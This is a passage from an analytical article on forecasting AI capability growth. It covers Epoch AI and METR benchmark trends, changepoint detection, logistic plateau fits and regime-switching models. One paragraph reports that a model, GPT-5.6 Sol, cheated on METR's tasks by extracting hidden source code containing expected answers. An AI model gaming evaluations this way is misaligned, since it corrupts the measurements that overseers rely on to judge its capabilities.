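| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
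| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

Epoch AI tested each curve using expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it fitted the curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from later scores, then added one model and repeated the process until it ran out of data. The initial cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. A curve that bends to follow random scatter will usually do badly in this test, because the scatter doesn't repeat.

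Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months, though it also calculated errors for the next release alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months. It prepared the data in four ways, one of which used the main numbered releases from three developers instead of record-setters, and the broad conclusions held across all four. It also checked whether removing a single model or, in the daily series, a tenth of the data would change which curve came first.

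The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split was the best curve across the three metrics, but on each one several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study couldn't establish a precise growth rate. Two curves with similar errors over six months can differ greatly over three years. The reasoning split implies that progress continues at today's pace, whereas an exponential implies that it keeps accelerating. The split also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in the summer of 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to.

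Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers haven't focused their training on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration might not show up. The result gives some reason to doubt that progress sped up everywhere, but the evidence isn't strong.

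The three accelerating metrics also overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. All of them concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and most of the benchmarks in the mathematics index are also used to calculate the ECI.

### Did reasoning models cause the 2024 acceleration?

The timing seems to count against this explanation. The estimated break came five months before the release of o1-preview, and even the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before it.

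One reply is that break dates are imprecise. The interval covers 17 months. When Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, just after o1-preview was released. The two series measure overlapping abilities, so the six-month gap between their break dates suggests that neither date is very reliable.

The April date also has a more specific problem. Epoch AI's fitted line can bend but can't jump. In its September 2026 figures, the line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the line for other models, and rises 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A continuous line that followed both trends would have to bend there, even if nothing had changed until September. An estimated break in April is therefore compatible with reasoning models as the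 main cause.

However, the scores of other models suggest that the pace did change earlier. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in the year or so between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The line of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages over these two periods.

Some of the difference may come from GPT-4, which was about 3 points above that line at release, so competitors spent much of the following year catching up. But 11 points a year is also faster than the 8 that Epoch AI found for the whole period before April 2024.

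Several changes happened within a few months of each other. Developers made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from automatic scores, and they let models use more computing power to answer a question. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models doesn't separate these changes. Reinforcement learning could also have improved models that don't write out long chains of reasoning. Most plausibly, reasoning models caused the jump and much of the faster growth that followed, but a smaller acceleration had already begun without them. The available scores can't show how much each contributed.

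### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

A more fundamental objection is that the ECI and METR's time horizon could share a measurement problem, in which case their agreement would mean little. For example, test designers choose tasks that challenge current models, which could stretch the recent part of both scales.

METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. Progress looked about a quarter faster with the new set, but the pace since 2024 was about 1.5 times the pace since 2023 with both sets, so the acceleration doesn't seem to depend on the exact mix of tasks. This is only a partial check because the two sets share most of their tasks and the two periods overlap.

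It also can't rule out that developers have increasingly trained their models on the kinds of work that both measures test. The WeirdML result would fit that explanation. The acceleration would then still be real for programming and mathematics, but it would be a mistake to assume that it applied to other work. This matters less for forecasts of automated software development than for forecasts of, say, the quality of legal advice.

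### Detecting a change as results arrive

Most of these methods analyze a completed series, whereas a forecaster has to decide after each new model whether the old trend still holds. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6 points, within the 90% range of about 127 to 138 that Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models gives for that date. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, well above the upper limit of 139. Epoch AI calculated these ranges with later data, so a forecaster at the time would have been less certain, but o1's score would already have been a good reason to suspect that the trend had changed.

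The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which Page introduced for industrial quality control in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), adds up such surprises. For each new result, the analyst calculates *z*, its distance above the forecast in units of the normal scatter, and updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + *z* − *k*)

The method raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k*, often 0.5, stops small deviations from building up. A second total can count results below the forecast.

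Suppose a new record arrives every six weeks, scores scatter around the trend by about 1.2 points (as recent records roughly do), and the pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. Ignoring scatter, the next three records are 1.75, 3.5 and 5.25 points above the old trend. That makes *z* about 1.5, 2.9 and 4.4, and the total rises to 1.0, 3.4 and 7.3. With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off at the third record, after four and a half months. If the pace rose only to 20 points a year, the alarm would go off at the fourth record, after six months.

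A lower threshold detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. The table shows approximate averages for a *k* of 0.5 and a simpler kind of change, in which every later result is one unit of scatter higher.

| Threshold *h* | Results between false alarms | Results needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |

A factory that measures hundreds of parts a day can use the highest threshold and still detect a change quickly. With eight frontier records a year, a threshold of 2 gives one false alarm every five years and a detection delay of about six months. Raising the threshold to 4 reduces false alarms to about one every 40 years but lengthens the delay to a year. Tracking more metrics could speed up detection, but ten independent metrics, each with a threshold of 2, would produce a false alarm about every six months.

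A slowdown is harder to detect because a series of records gets no new data when progress stops. The forecaster has to compare the existing record with the rising trend. o1 held the record for more than three months without any lasting slowdown, and a trend of 14 points a year rises by almost 4 points in that time. An alarm for plateaus would have to tolerate gaps at least that large between the record and the trend.

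*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that produces a probability of change instead of an alarm. It weights each possible date of the latest change by how well the data since that date predicted each new result. The forecaster must specify how often changes occur. Someone who expects one change every three years, with eight records a year, would start with about a 4% chance of a change at each record. If a surprising new score is 20 times as probable after a change as under the old trend, the probability of a change rises to about 47%. A second such score raises it to about 95%.

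If the forecaster expected a change only once a decade, the same two scores would give about 20% and 84%. With so few changes on record, the forecaster has little basis for choosing between these starting assumptions, though the choice matters less as surprising results accumulate.

### Was there a second change of pace in 2026?

Epoch AI's public data up to August 2026 show no clear second acceleration. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points in June, only half a point above the trend for reasoning models. By 13 August no model had beaten it and the trend had reached 164.5, but the record was still within the 90% range.

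A bent line fitted to the 13 record-setting reasoning models has its most likely break in late October 2025, when the slope rises from about 12.6 to 17.3 points a year. The bend improves the fit enough to lower the first term of BIC by about 4.5, but the two extra parameters add a penalty of 5.1. A straight line is therefore still slightly preferable, though with so few models this comparison could easily miss a modest acceleration.

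Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a dashboard that republishes Epoch AI's scores, put the frontier at 174 in November 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's September trend implied about 168 for early November, with a 90% range that reached about 174. A score at the top of that range would be a reason to watch the next few releases closely.

Part of the jump may come from a change in the scale. GPT-4 scores 122 on the dashboard but scored 126 in Epoch AI's September data. Epoch AI keeps only the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fixed when it updates the index, and the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has grown from 4 points to 8. If the update also stretched the scale above GPT-5 by a third, a model at 168 on the old scale would score 174 on the new one without any change of pace. Comparing the old and new scores of a model like Claude Fable 5 would show whether this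 happened.

The best evidence for a second acceleration comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Globaia reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models' scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

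The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR sees two possible reasons for the lower figure. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, some of its rapid progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more heavily to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. The public frontier gives a similar ratio (17.3 / 12.6 ≈ 1.4), but that estimate is too uncertain to show which explanation is right.

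Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's own progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that the frontier as a whole did.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A factor of 2 is well inside METR's interval, so the data alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the company waited until the whole interval was above 2, it might respond months late to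 a doubling of pace that had already happened.

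## Forecasting a plateau from S-shaped curves

Frontier AI capability is still rising, so forecasters have to infer a plateau from data that don't contain one. A common approach is to fit an S-shaped curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off. The fitted curve shows when growth should slow and at what level it should stop. But curves that level off at very different heights can look the same for years.

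### The ceiling and the inflection point

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic:

*h*(*t*) = *K* × σ(*r* × (*t* − *t*₀)) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

This is the same sigmoid σ that converts a model's capability into a predicted benchmark score, but here it describes growth over time, and its maximum is an unknown ceiling *K* instead of 100%. The curve gains the most per month at the inflection point, *t*₀, when *h* is exactly half of *K*. The proportional growth rate is *r* × (1 − *h*/*K*), where *r* is the initial rate, so it falls from the start and reaches half of *r* at the inflection point.

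The table compares an exponential with two logistics that start at the same value and the same growth rate.

| Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 10 | Logistic with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 50 |

After more than six doublings, when pure exponential growth would have reached 1, the two logistic curves are at 0.91 and 0.99. Their values differ by only 8%, even though one ceiling is ten times the other. The gap is obvious by the time the exponential would have reached 10, but by then the lower curve is already at its inflection point.

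A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling grows almost exponentially at first. It then falls below that exponential by a percentage equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 20% of the ceiling, it is 20% below the exponential, and the inflection point is two of the original doubling times away. If the original doubling time is four months, a forecaster who detects the shortfall at that point has eight months' warning of the inflection point.

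A 20% shortfall is hard to detect in time horizons, though, because METR describes the uncertainty from its choice of tasks alone as often a factor of 2 in either direction. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate *r* from the same data, and slower growth without a ceiling can look much like faster growth with one.

### Why METR fits an exponential

METR cites this problem as a reason for fitting an exponential to its time horizons. In a revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) note that a two-parameter exponential already explained at least 96% of the variation among 12 frontier models, and they thought a curve with more parameters would probably fit noise. Because the trend showed no sign of levelling off, they considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR's website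 adds that small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

These are good reasons to distrust a fitted ceiling, but they aren't evidence that no ceiling exists. The choice of curve also greatly affects long forecasts. Kwa and colleagues calculate that AI would reach a horizon of one working month 4.8 years after o1's release if the horizon starts at o1's 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days. AI would never reach that horizon if progress followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of a few hours.

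### A plateau forecast from METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the preprint in February 2026. If the curve is right, the number of minutes gained per month had already peaked by then.

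They also propose a more detailed model, in which reasoning is a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying base model:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms are both logistic functions of release date that rise from 0 to 1, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The coefficients *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each term contributes. In this account, larger models and more data drove growth until the cost became prohibitive, and reasoning drove it after that. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning term.

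A theorem in the paper explains how several technologies that each level off can produce one long period of growth. It concerns the product of *k* logistics with the same growth rate, a ceiling of 1, and evenly spaced inflection points. Each logistic grows exponentially well before its inflection point and is nearly constant well after it. With three logistics, the product initially grows at three times the rate of a single one. This falls to twice the single rate after the first inflection point and to the single rate after the second. After the third, the product is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling, so little growth is left.

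The theorem therefore produces sustained growth and then a plateau, but proportional growth slows throughout, because a product of plain logistics always bends downwards on a logarithmic axis. METR's horizons have bent upwards, with a shorter doubling time since 2024 than since 2023. The fitted model can match that because it adds 1 to its reasoning term, so reasoning contributes almost nothing at first and then multiplies the horizon by a growing factor. The theorem thus helps explain the plateau in the fitted model but not the acceleration before it.

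A time horizon also has no obvious ceiling, whereas a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to complete tasks of any length at a given success rate would have an infinite horizon at that rate. Small gains in reliability can also lengthen the horizon a lot. If any mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5% it has the same chance of completing 138. Accuracy per step could therefore flatten as it approaches 100% while the horizon kept doubling.

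### How good is the fit?

The single logistic fits best by far on the measure that Ge and colleagues report, mean squared error. It scores 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 5, 14 and 18 minutes.

But measuring errors in minutes gives most of the weight to the latest models. If a curve predicts twice GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes, it adds 29 to the sum of squared errors. An error of only 10% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds 299. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of 2 counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, because they fitted the single logistic by minimizing squared error in minutes and the other curves by different criteria.

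The single logistic fits the last year or so of the data fairly well but the previous five years poorly. A logistic with this inflection date that passes close to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, less than a fifth of what METR measured.

The advantage on recent models is also small compared with the measurement error. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so cutting the typical error from 18 minutes to 5 is weak evidence for a different kind of curve.

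All of these errors are in-sample, meaning the researchers judged each curve on the same data they had fitted it to. The two-part curve uses six parameters to fit 15 models, whereas the exponential uses two. Epoch AI did compare curves on later scores, but none of its eight candidates was S-shaped.

The date of the base part's inflection point is especially uncertain. It falls a month after the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released, which had no reasoning training. At least five of the six later models in the data are reasoning models. The data therefore contain almost no direct evidence of how base models progressed after that, so the split of later gains between the two parts depends largely on the assumed shape of the curves.

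Ge and colleagues present their work as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, and they think continued exponential growth is also plausible. They later turned it into a position paper with a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

### Has the horizon passed the predicted ceiling?

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so later measurements can test the ceiling implied by the single curve. o3 came out seven weeks before the inflection date with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4 came out five weeks after it with a horizon of 109 minutes. Interpolating between them gives a horizon of about 103 minutes at the inflection date, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

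METR had already published a higher horizon, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. That model was not among the 15. The measurement alone doesn't refute the curve, since its 95% interval starts at 110 minutes.

Most of the 2026 measurements use METR's version 1.1 tasks, on which some models have longer horizons than on the earlier version. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, the largest increase METR reported. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage is a generous adjustment and gives 5.3 hours.

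| Model and tasks | Measured horizon | Implied ceiling | Horizon ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4.8 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, version 1.1 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 5.3 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.1 |

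The longer horizons are imprecise. In a March 2026 note, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves to the success rate would lower recent horizons by up to 35%, and that errors in the human times might be inflating those horizons by about 30%. Claude Opus 4.6's result also fell by 40% without the publicly available tasks, mainly because the model did very well on a few long research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

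However, only several of these corrections together would bring Claude Opus 4.6 below the adjusted ceiling. When METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some models still had horizons above eight hours. The forecast of a plateau at three to five hours has almost certainly failed.

### Does the two-part version survive?

The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Measurements from the first half of the year are therefore not enough to distinguish the two.

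Its ceiling follows from similar reasoning. At the inflection point in June 2026, the reasoning part is at half its maximum, so it can at most double the horizon after that. The base part passed its inflection point 18 months earlier, so it has less growth left. Extending GPT-5's 138-minute horizon at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about 6.7 hours in early June 2026. Doubling that suggests a plateau at around 13 hours, or 21 hours with the same 55% adjustment, plus any remaining growth in the base part.

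METR's measurements in mid-2026 are very weak evidence of such a plateau, although they look like the start of one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12.0 hours in February, and GPT-5.6 Sol had one of 11.3 hours in June. But METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 11.3-hour figure counts cheating attempts as failures. Excluding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

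METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes version 1.1 as nearly saturated, with no task longer than 30 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* noted in October 2026 that METR's data still lacked several newer frontier models. It put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, almost the same as METR's January figure of 131 days. The additional data did not show slower growth, but they included few models from the months that matter most for this test.

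The November 2026 results from Kinniment and colleagues at METR, who used much longer tasks, are more direct evidence about the forecast. Faisal, relaying a report by The Information, writes that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, roughly twice the higher estimate of the ceiling, 21 hours. If the reported horizon is right, the two-part forecast has probably failed as well. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against the single logistic, because the figure is second-hand, the task set had changed again and the ceiling is approximate.

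A defender of the forecast could reply that a third technology had arrived in the meantime. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau only if there is no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. That condition is sensible, but the forecast is very hard to refute unless the forecaster specifies in advance what would count as a breakthrough. Otherwise, a defender could treat any continued growth as evidence of a new one.

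### Curves with several waves

Other researchers build successive breakthroughs into the curve from the start. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, add logistics together instead of multiplying them:

*L*(*t*) = *a*₀ + Σ *a*ᵢ / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*ᵢ)/*w*ᵢ))

Wave *i* contributes a total of *a*ᵢ and grows fastest at date *m*ᵢ, and a larger *w*ᵢ spreads its growth over a longer period. The researchers chose this form because AI has had several periods of enthusiasm separated by slumps. They fitted it to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and checked the results against other data, including counts of AI papers since 2008. They estimate that the current wave grew fastest in about 2024 and will fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives.

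These counts are a poor measure of capability. A system that barely improves on its predecessors adds as much to the total as one that transforms the field, and researchers can publish more papers without making faster progress. The estimated peak also falls just after the end of the data, and the inflection point of Ge and colleagues' reasoning part comes about seven months after their last model. Both dates depend heavily on assuming that the curve is symmetrical, because the data contain little or nothing from its second half.

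A more basic problem is that a wave is almost undetectable when it begins. Suppose the first wave has a ceiling of 10 and peaks in year 0, the second has a ceiling of 100 and peaks in year 10, and *w* is one year for both. In year 3, the first wave contributes 9.5 and the second only 0.09, so an analyst would reasonably forecast a plateau near 10. By year 8, the second wave contributes 12, which is more than the first wave's ceiling. If the measurements had even a 1% error, no method of fitting the year-3 data could recover the second wave's ceiling.

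Jin et al. and Ge et al. agree with many believers in continued growth that it will last only if new waves keep arriving. Ge et al. interpret METR's exponential as an implicit prediction that new waves will keep arriving. A forecaster who projects an S-shaped curve with no further waves assumes that they won't. Neither assumption comes from the curve itself, so a forecaster needs other evidence about what might cause the next wave.

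### The claims in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall

There has already been one prominent forecast of this kind about AI. Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers thought capabilities were levelling off before reasoning training produced a second wave of improvement. By late 2024, people often claimed that scaling, or training ever larger models on more data, had hit a wall.

This was wrong within months as a forecast of the frontier. The longest horizon METR had measured rose from 39 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, to 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. In a METR note, one of its researchers estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper appeared in March 2025.

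The narrower claim about scaling is harder to judge. On the ECI, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points in the year to February 2025, so these models had not stalled by then. Since then, developers have added reasoning to nearly all their leading models, which leaves little evidence of what larger models alone would have achieved. Even if the gains from scaling shrank, it was a mistake to infer that overall progress would stop.

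The next wave had already begun when these claims were circulating, but the first reasoning models' scores did not yet stand out from the older trend. A forecaster who knew how these models worked, and that developers had only just started training them this way, had better reason to expect further growth than one who looked only at the scores.

Forecasters in other fields have also predicted a levelling-off too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites United Nations projections in which falling birth rates repeatedly stopped falling, and forecasts of solar power that levelled off year after year while installations kept growing. It ranks a paper about METR's graph as worse than either. The essay accepts that birth rates must flatten eventually and objects only to the assumption that they will do so now. But its author picked forecasts that had failed,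 so these examples don't show how often such forecasts are right.

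## Models in which progress switches between phases

Switching models treat a change of pace as a random event that has some probability in every period, whereas an S-shaped curve assumes a slowdown and a straight line rules one out. Economists have studied recessions this way since *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) modelled US output as switching between a phase of growth and a phase of decline. For AI, such a model would give the probability that the current pace will last, but that probability has to be estimated from past switches, and AI has had very few.

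### Growth with a hidden phase

In the simplest version, growth in quarter *t* is

*y*ₜ = *m*(*s*ₜ) + *ε*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is the phase, *m*(*s*ₜ) is the average growth in that phase, and *ε*ₜ is normally distributed random scatter with standard deviation *σ*. The forecaster sees the growth but not the phase.

The phase follows a Markov chain, meaning that next quarter's phase depends on the past only through this quarter's phase. The transition probabilities are the chances of staying in a phase or leaving it. For the example in this section, they are:

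| | Fast next quarter | Slow next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fast this quarter | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Slow this quarter | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that the frontier gains an average of 4 ECI points a quarter in the fast phase and 2 in the slow phase, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The fast average equals 16 points a year, close to the rate Epoch AI found after April 2024, and the slow average equals 8, close to the rate it found before then. The transition probabilities are invented.

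Economists can check the model against official US recession dates. According to *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016), output grew at an average of 4.5% a year in quarters that the dating committee classed as expansions, and 95% of those quarters were followed by another quarter of expansion. A model fitted to output alone, without the official dates, gave very similar numbers.

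A recession might be just a run of bad luck, and the phases might be labels added afterwards. Similarly, the year after GPT-4 could have been a run of small gains at an unchanged underlying pace. Testing for a second phase is difficult because, if there is only one, the transition probabilities don't describe anything and the usual thresholds for statistical significance don't apply. One solution is to simulate many histories with a single phase and see how often they seem to contain two.

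### Updating the probability each quarter

The model's main tool is a filter, which revises the probability of each phase as data arrive. It has three steps:

1. Predict the probability of each phase before seeing the quarter's growth.
2. Calculate how likely the observed growth would be in each phase.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each phase, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

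Say the predicted probability of the fast phase is 0.9, and the frontier then gains only 1.5 points. The likelihood of that gain in a phase with mean *m* is proportional to exp(−(1.5 − *m*)² / (2 × 1.5²)), which is 0.249 for the fast phase and 0.946 for the slow one. The updated probability of the fast phase is

(0.9 × 0.249) / (0.9 × 0.249 + 0.1 × 0.946) = 0.70

To predict the next quarter, the forecaster allows for a switch in either direction. Progress may have been fast and stayed fast, or been slow and sped up, so the probability that it will be fast is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.69. A second gain of 1.5 points lowers this probability to 0.37. The table continues the example with two possible results for the third quarter.

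| Quarter and gain | Probability of fast phase before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1.5 points | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Second, 1.5 points | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Third, 1.5 points | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Third, 4.5 points instead | 0.46 | 0.76 |

A gain of exactly 3 points would leave the probability unchanged, because it is equally likely in both phases.

Later data also change the estimates for earlier quarters. The second weak quarter lowers the probability that the first belonged to the fast phase from 0.70 to 0.48, because phases tend to persist. Economists call this smoothing. Since 2005, Hamilton has published each quarter's recession probability after one further quarter of data, and reports that these probabilities have tracked the official recession dates very well without later revision.

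The example assumes that the forecaster knows the two averages, the scatter and the transition probabilities. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate them by finding the values that make the whole observed series most likely, and errors in those estimates affect the filter's probabilities. If the fast phase averaged 3.5 points a quarter instead of 4, the probability of being in it after the same two weak quarters would be 0.58 instead of 0.37. Alvarez, Camacho and Ruiz derived margins of error for such probabilities and found that they shrink when the phases' averages are far apart, the scatter is small and the phases are persistent. In this example the averages are only 2 points apart, not much more than the scatter.

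The frontier also fits the model's assumptions poorly. It can never fall, yet a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a 9% chance of negative growth. A quarter without a major release shows no growth, and the next may show two quarters' worth. A forecaster could avoid some of these problems by modelling individual releases instead of quarterly gains, as several methods for detecting breaks do.

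### How long phases last

The transition probabilities determine the average length of a phase. Let *p* be the chance of staying in a phase for another quarter and *L* its expected length. The phase lasts at least one quarter, and with probability *p* it continues, in which case the expected remaining length is *L* again. Therefore

*L* = 1 + *pL*, so *L* = 1 / (1 − *p*)

The fast phase in the example lasts 10 quarters on average and the slow phase 5, but individual phases vary a lot. One fast phase in ten ends after a single quarter, and about half end within seven.

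The same probabilities give forecasts for any number of quarters ahead. In the long run, the frontier spends 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2), or two thirds, of its time in the fast phase. The current phase matters less and less as the forecast extends further:

P(fast in *k* quarters) = 2/3 + 0.7^*k* × (P(fast now) − 2/3)

The 0.7 is the probability that a fast phase continues (0.9) minus the probability that a slow phase turns fast (0.2). The probability of a fast phase four quarters from now is 0.75 if the present phase is fast and 0.51 if it is slow.

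Switching between phases brings the growth forecasts for fast and slow starts closer together. If phases never changed, the frontier would gain an average of 16 points over the next year starting from a fast phase and 8 starting from a slow one. With switching, the averages are 14.5 from a fast phase and 11.0 from a slow one. A forecaster who has seen the two weak quarters, and so gives the fast phase a probability of 0.37, would expect a gain of 12.3 points. Switching also makes the outcome more uncertain. For a year that starts in a fast phase, the standard deviation of the gain rises from 3.0 points to 3.8.

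### Too few transitions

These forecasts depend on transition probabilities that AI data barely constrain. If the current fast phase began in April 2024 and no later shift counts as a new phase, it had lasted about ten quarters by October 2026.

Let *q* be the chance that the phase ends in any given quarter. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior treats every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The chance of surviving ten quarters is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, so after ten quarters without an exit the probability density of *q* is

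11 × (1 − *q*)¹⁰

This distribution has a mean of 1/12, or about 8%, with a 5th percentile of about 0.5% and a 95th percentile of 24%. An exit chance of 0.5% per quarter implies an average phase of about 50 years, while 24% implies about four quarters. Ten quarters without an exit therefore provide little information about how much longer the phase will last.

Averaging over all values of *q* gives a 27% chance that the phase will end within the next four quarters. This figure depends heavily on the starting assumption. A uniform prior implies an average exit chance of 50% a quarter before any data arrive, which is implausibly high. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who knows little, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It lowers the mean quarterly exit chance after ten quarters from 8% to under 5%.

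Davidson used similar reasoning to forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that his report assumes forecasters know almost nothing about how AI development works. This makes the choice of prior important in his forecast too.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether one ambiguous shift is counted. Globaia reports METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier as a whole also changed phase in October 2025. The phase that began in April 2024 would then have ended after six quarters, and the uniform prior would give a mean exit chance of 25% a quarter, three times as high as before.

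Even decades of economic data can leave wide uncertainty about how long a phase lasts. In *Business Cycle Turning Points, a New Coincident Index*, Kim and Nelson (1998) fitted a switching model to four monthly indicators of the US economy from 1960 to 1995. Their central estimate of the chance that a boom would continue for another month was 97.6%, which corresponds to an average boom of 42 months. The 95% interval ran from 95.4% to 99.1%, which corresponds to an average boom of 22 to 111 months. The interval was this wide even though the data covered several recessions and the prior included earlier knowledge of business cycles.

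### Does a phase become likelier to end as it ages?

With constant transition probabilities, a phase that has lasted ten quarters is no more likely to end in the next quarter than one that has just begun. This is a strong assumption. A fast phase might become more likely to end as it ages, because developers exhaust the gains from a new method. Or a phase might become less likely to end the longer it lasts, since its length suggests that whatever drives it is unusually durable. Economists call either pattern duration dependence.

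A forecast can change a great deal depending on whether the chance of leaving a phase rises as the phase goes on. If the exit chance is a constant 10% a quarter, a phase has a 35% chance of outlasting ten quarters. If it starts at 2% and rises by 2 percentage points each quarter, that chance is similar, at 31%. But once a phase has lasted that long, the chance that it ends within the next year is 34% with the constant exit chance and 68% with the rising one. Seeing one phase outlast ten quarters provides almost no evidence about which is right.

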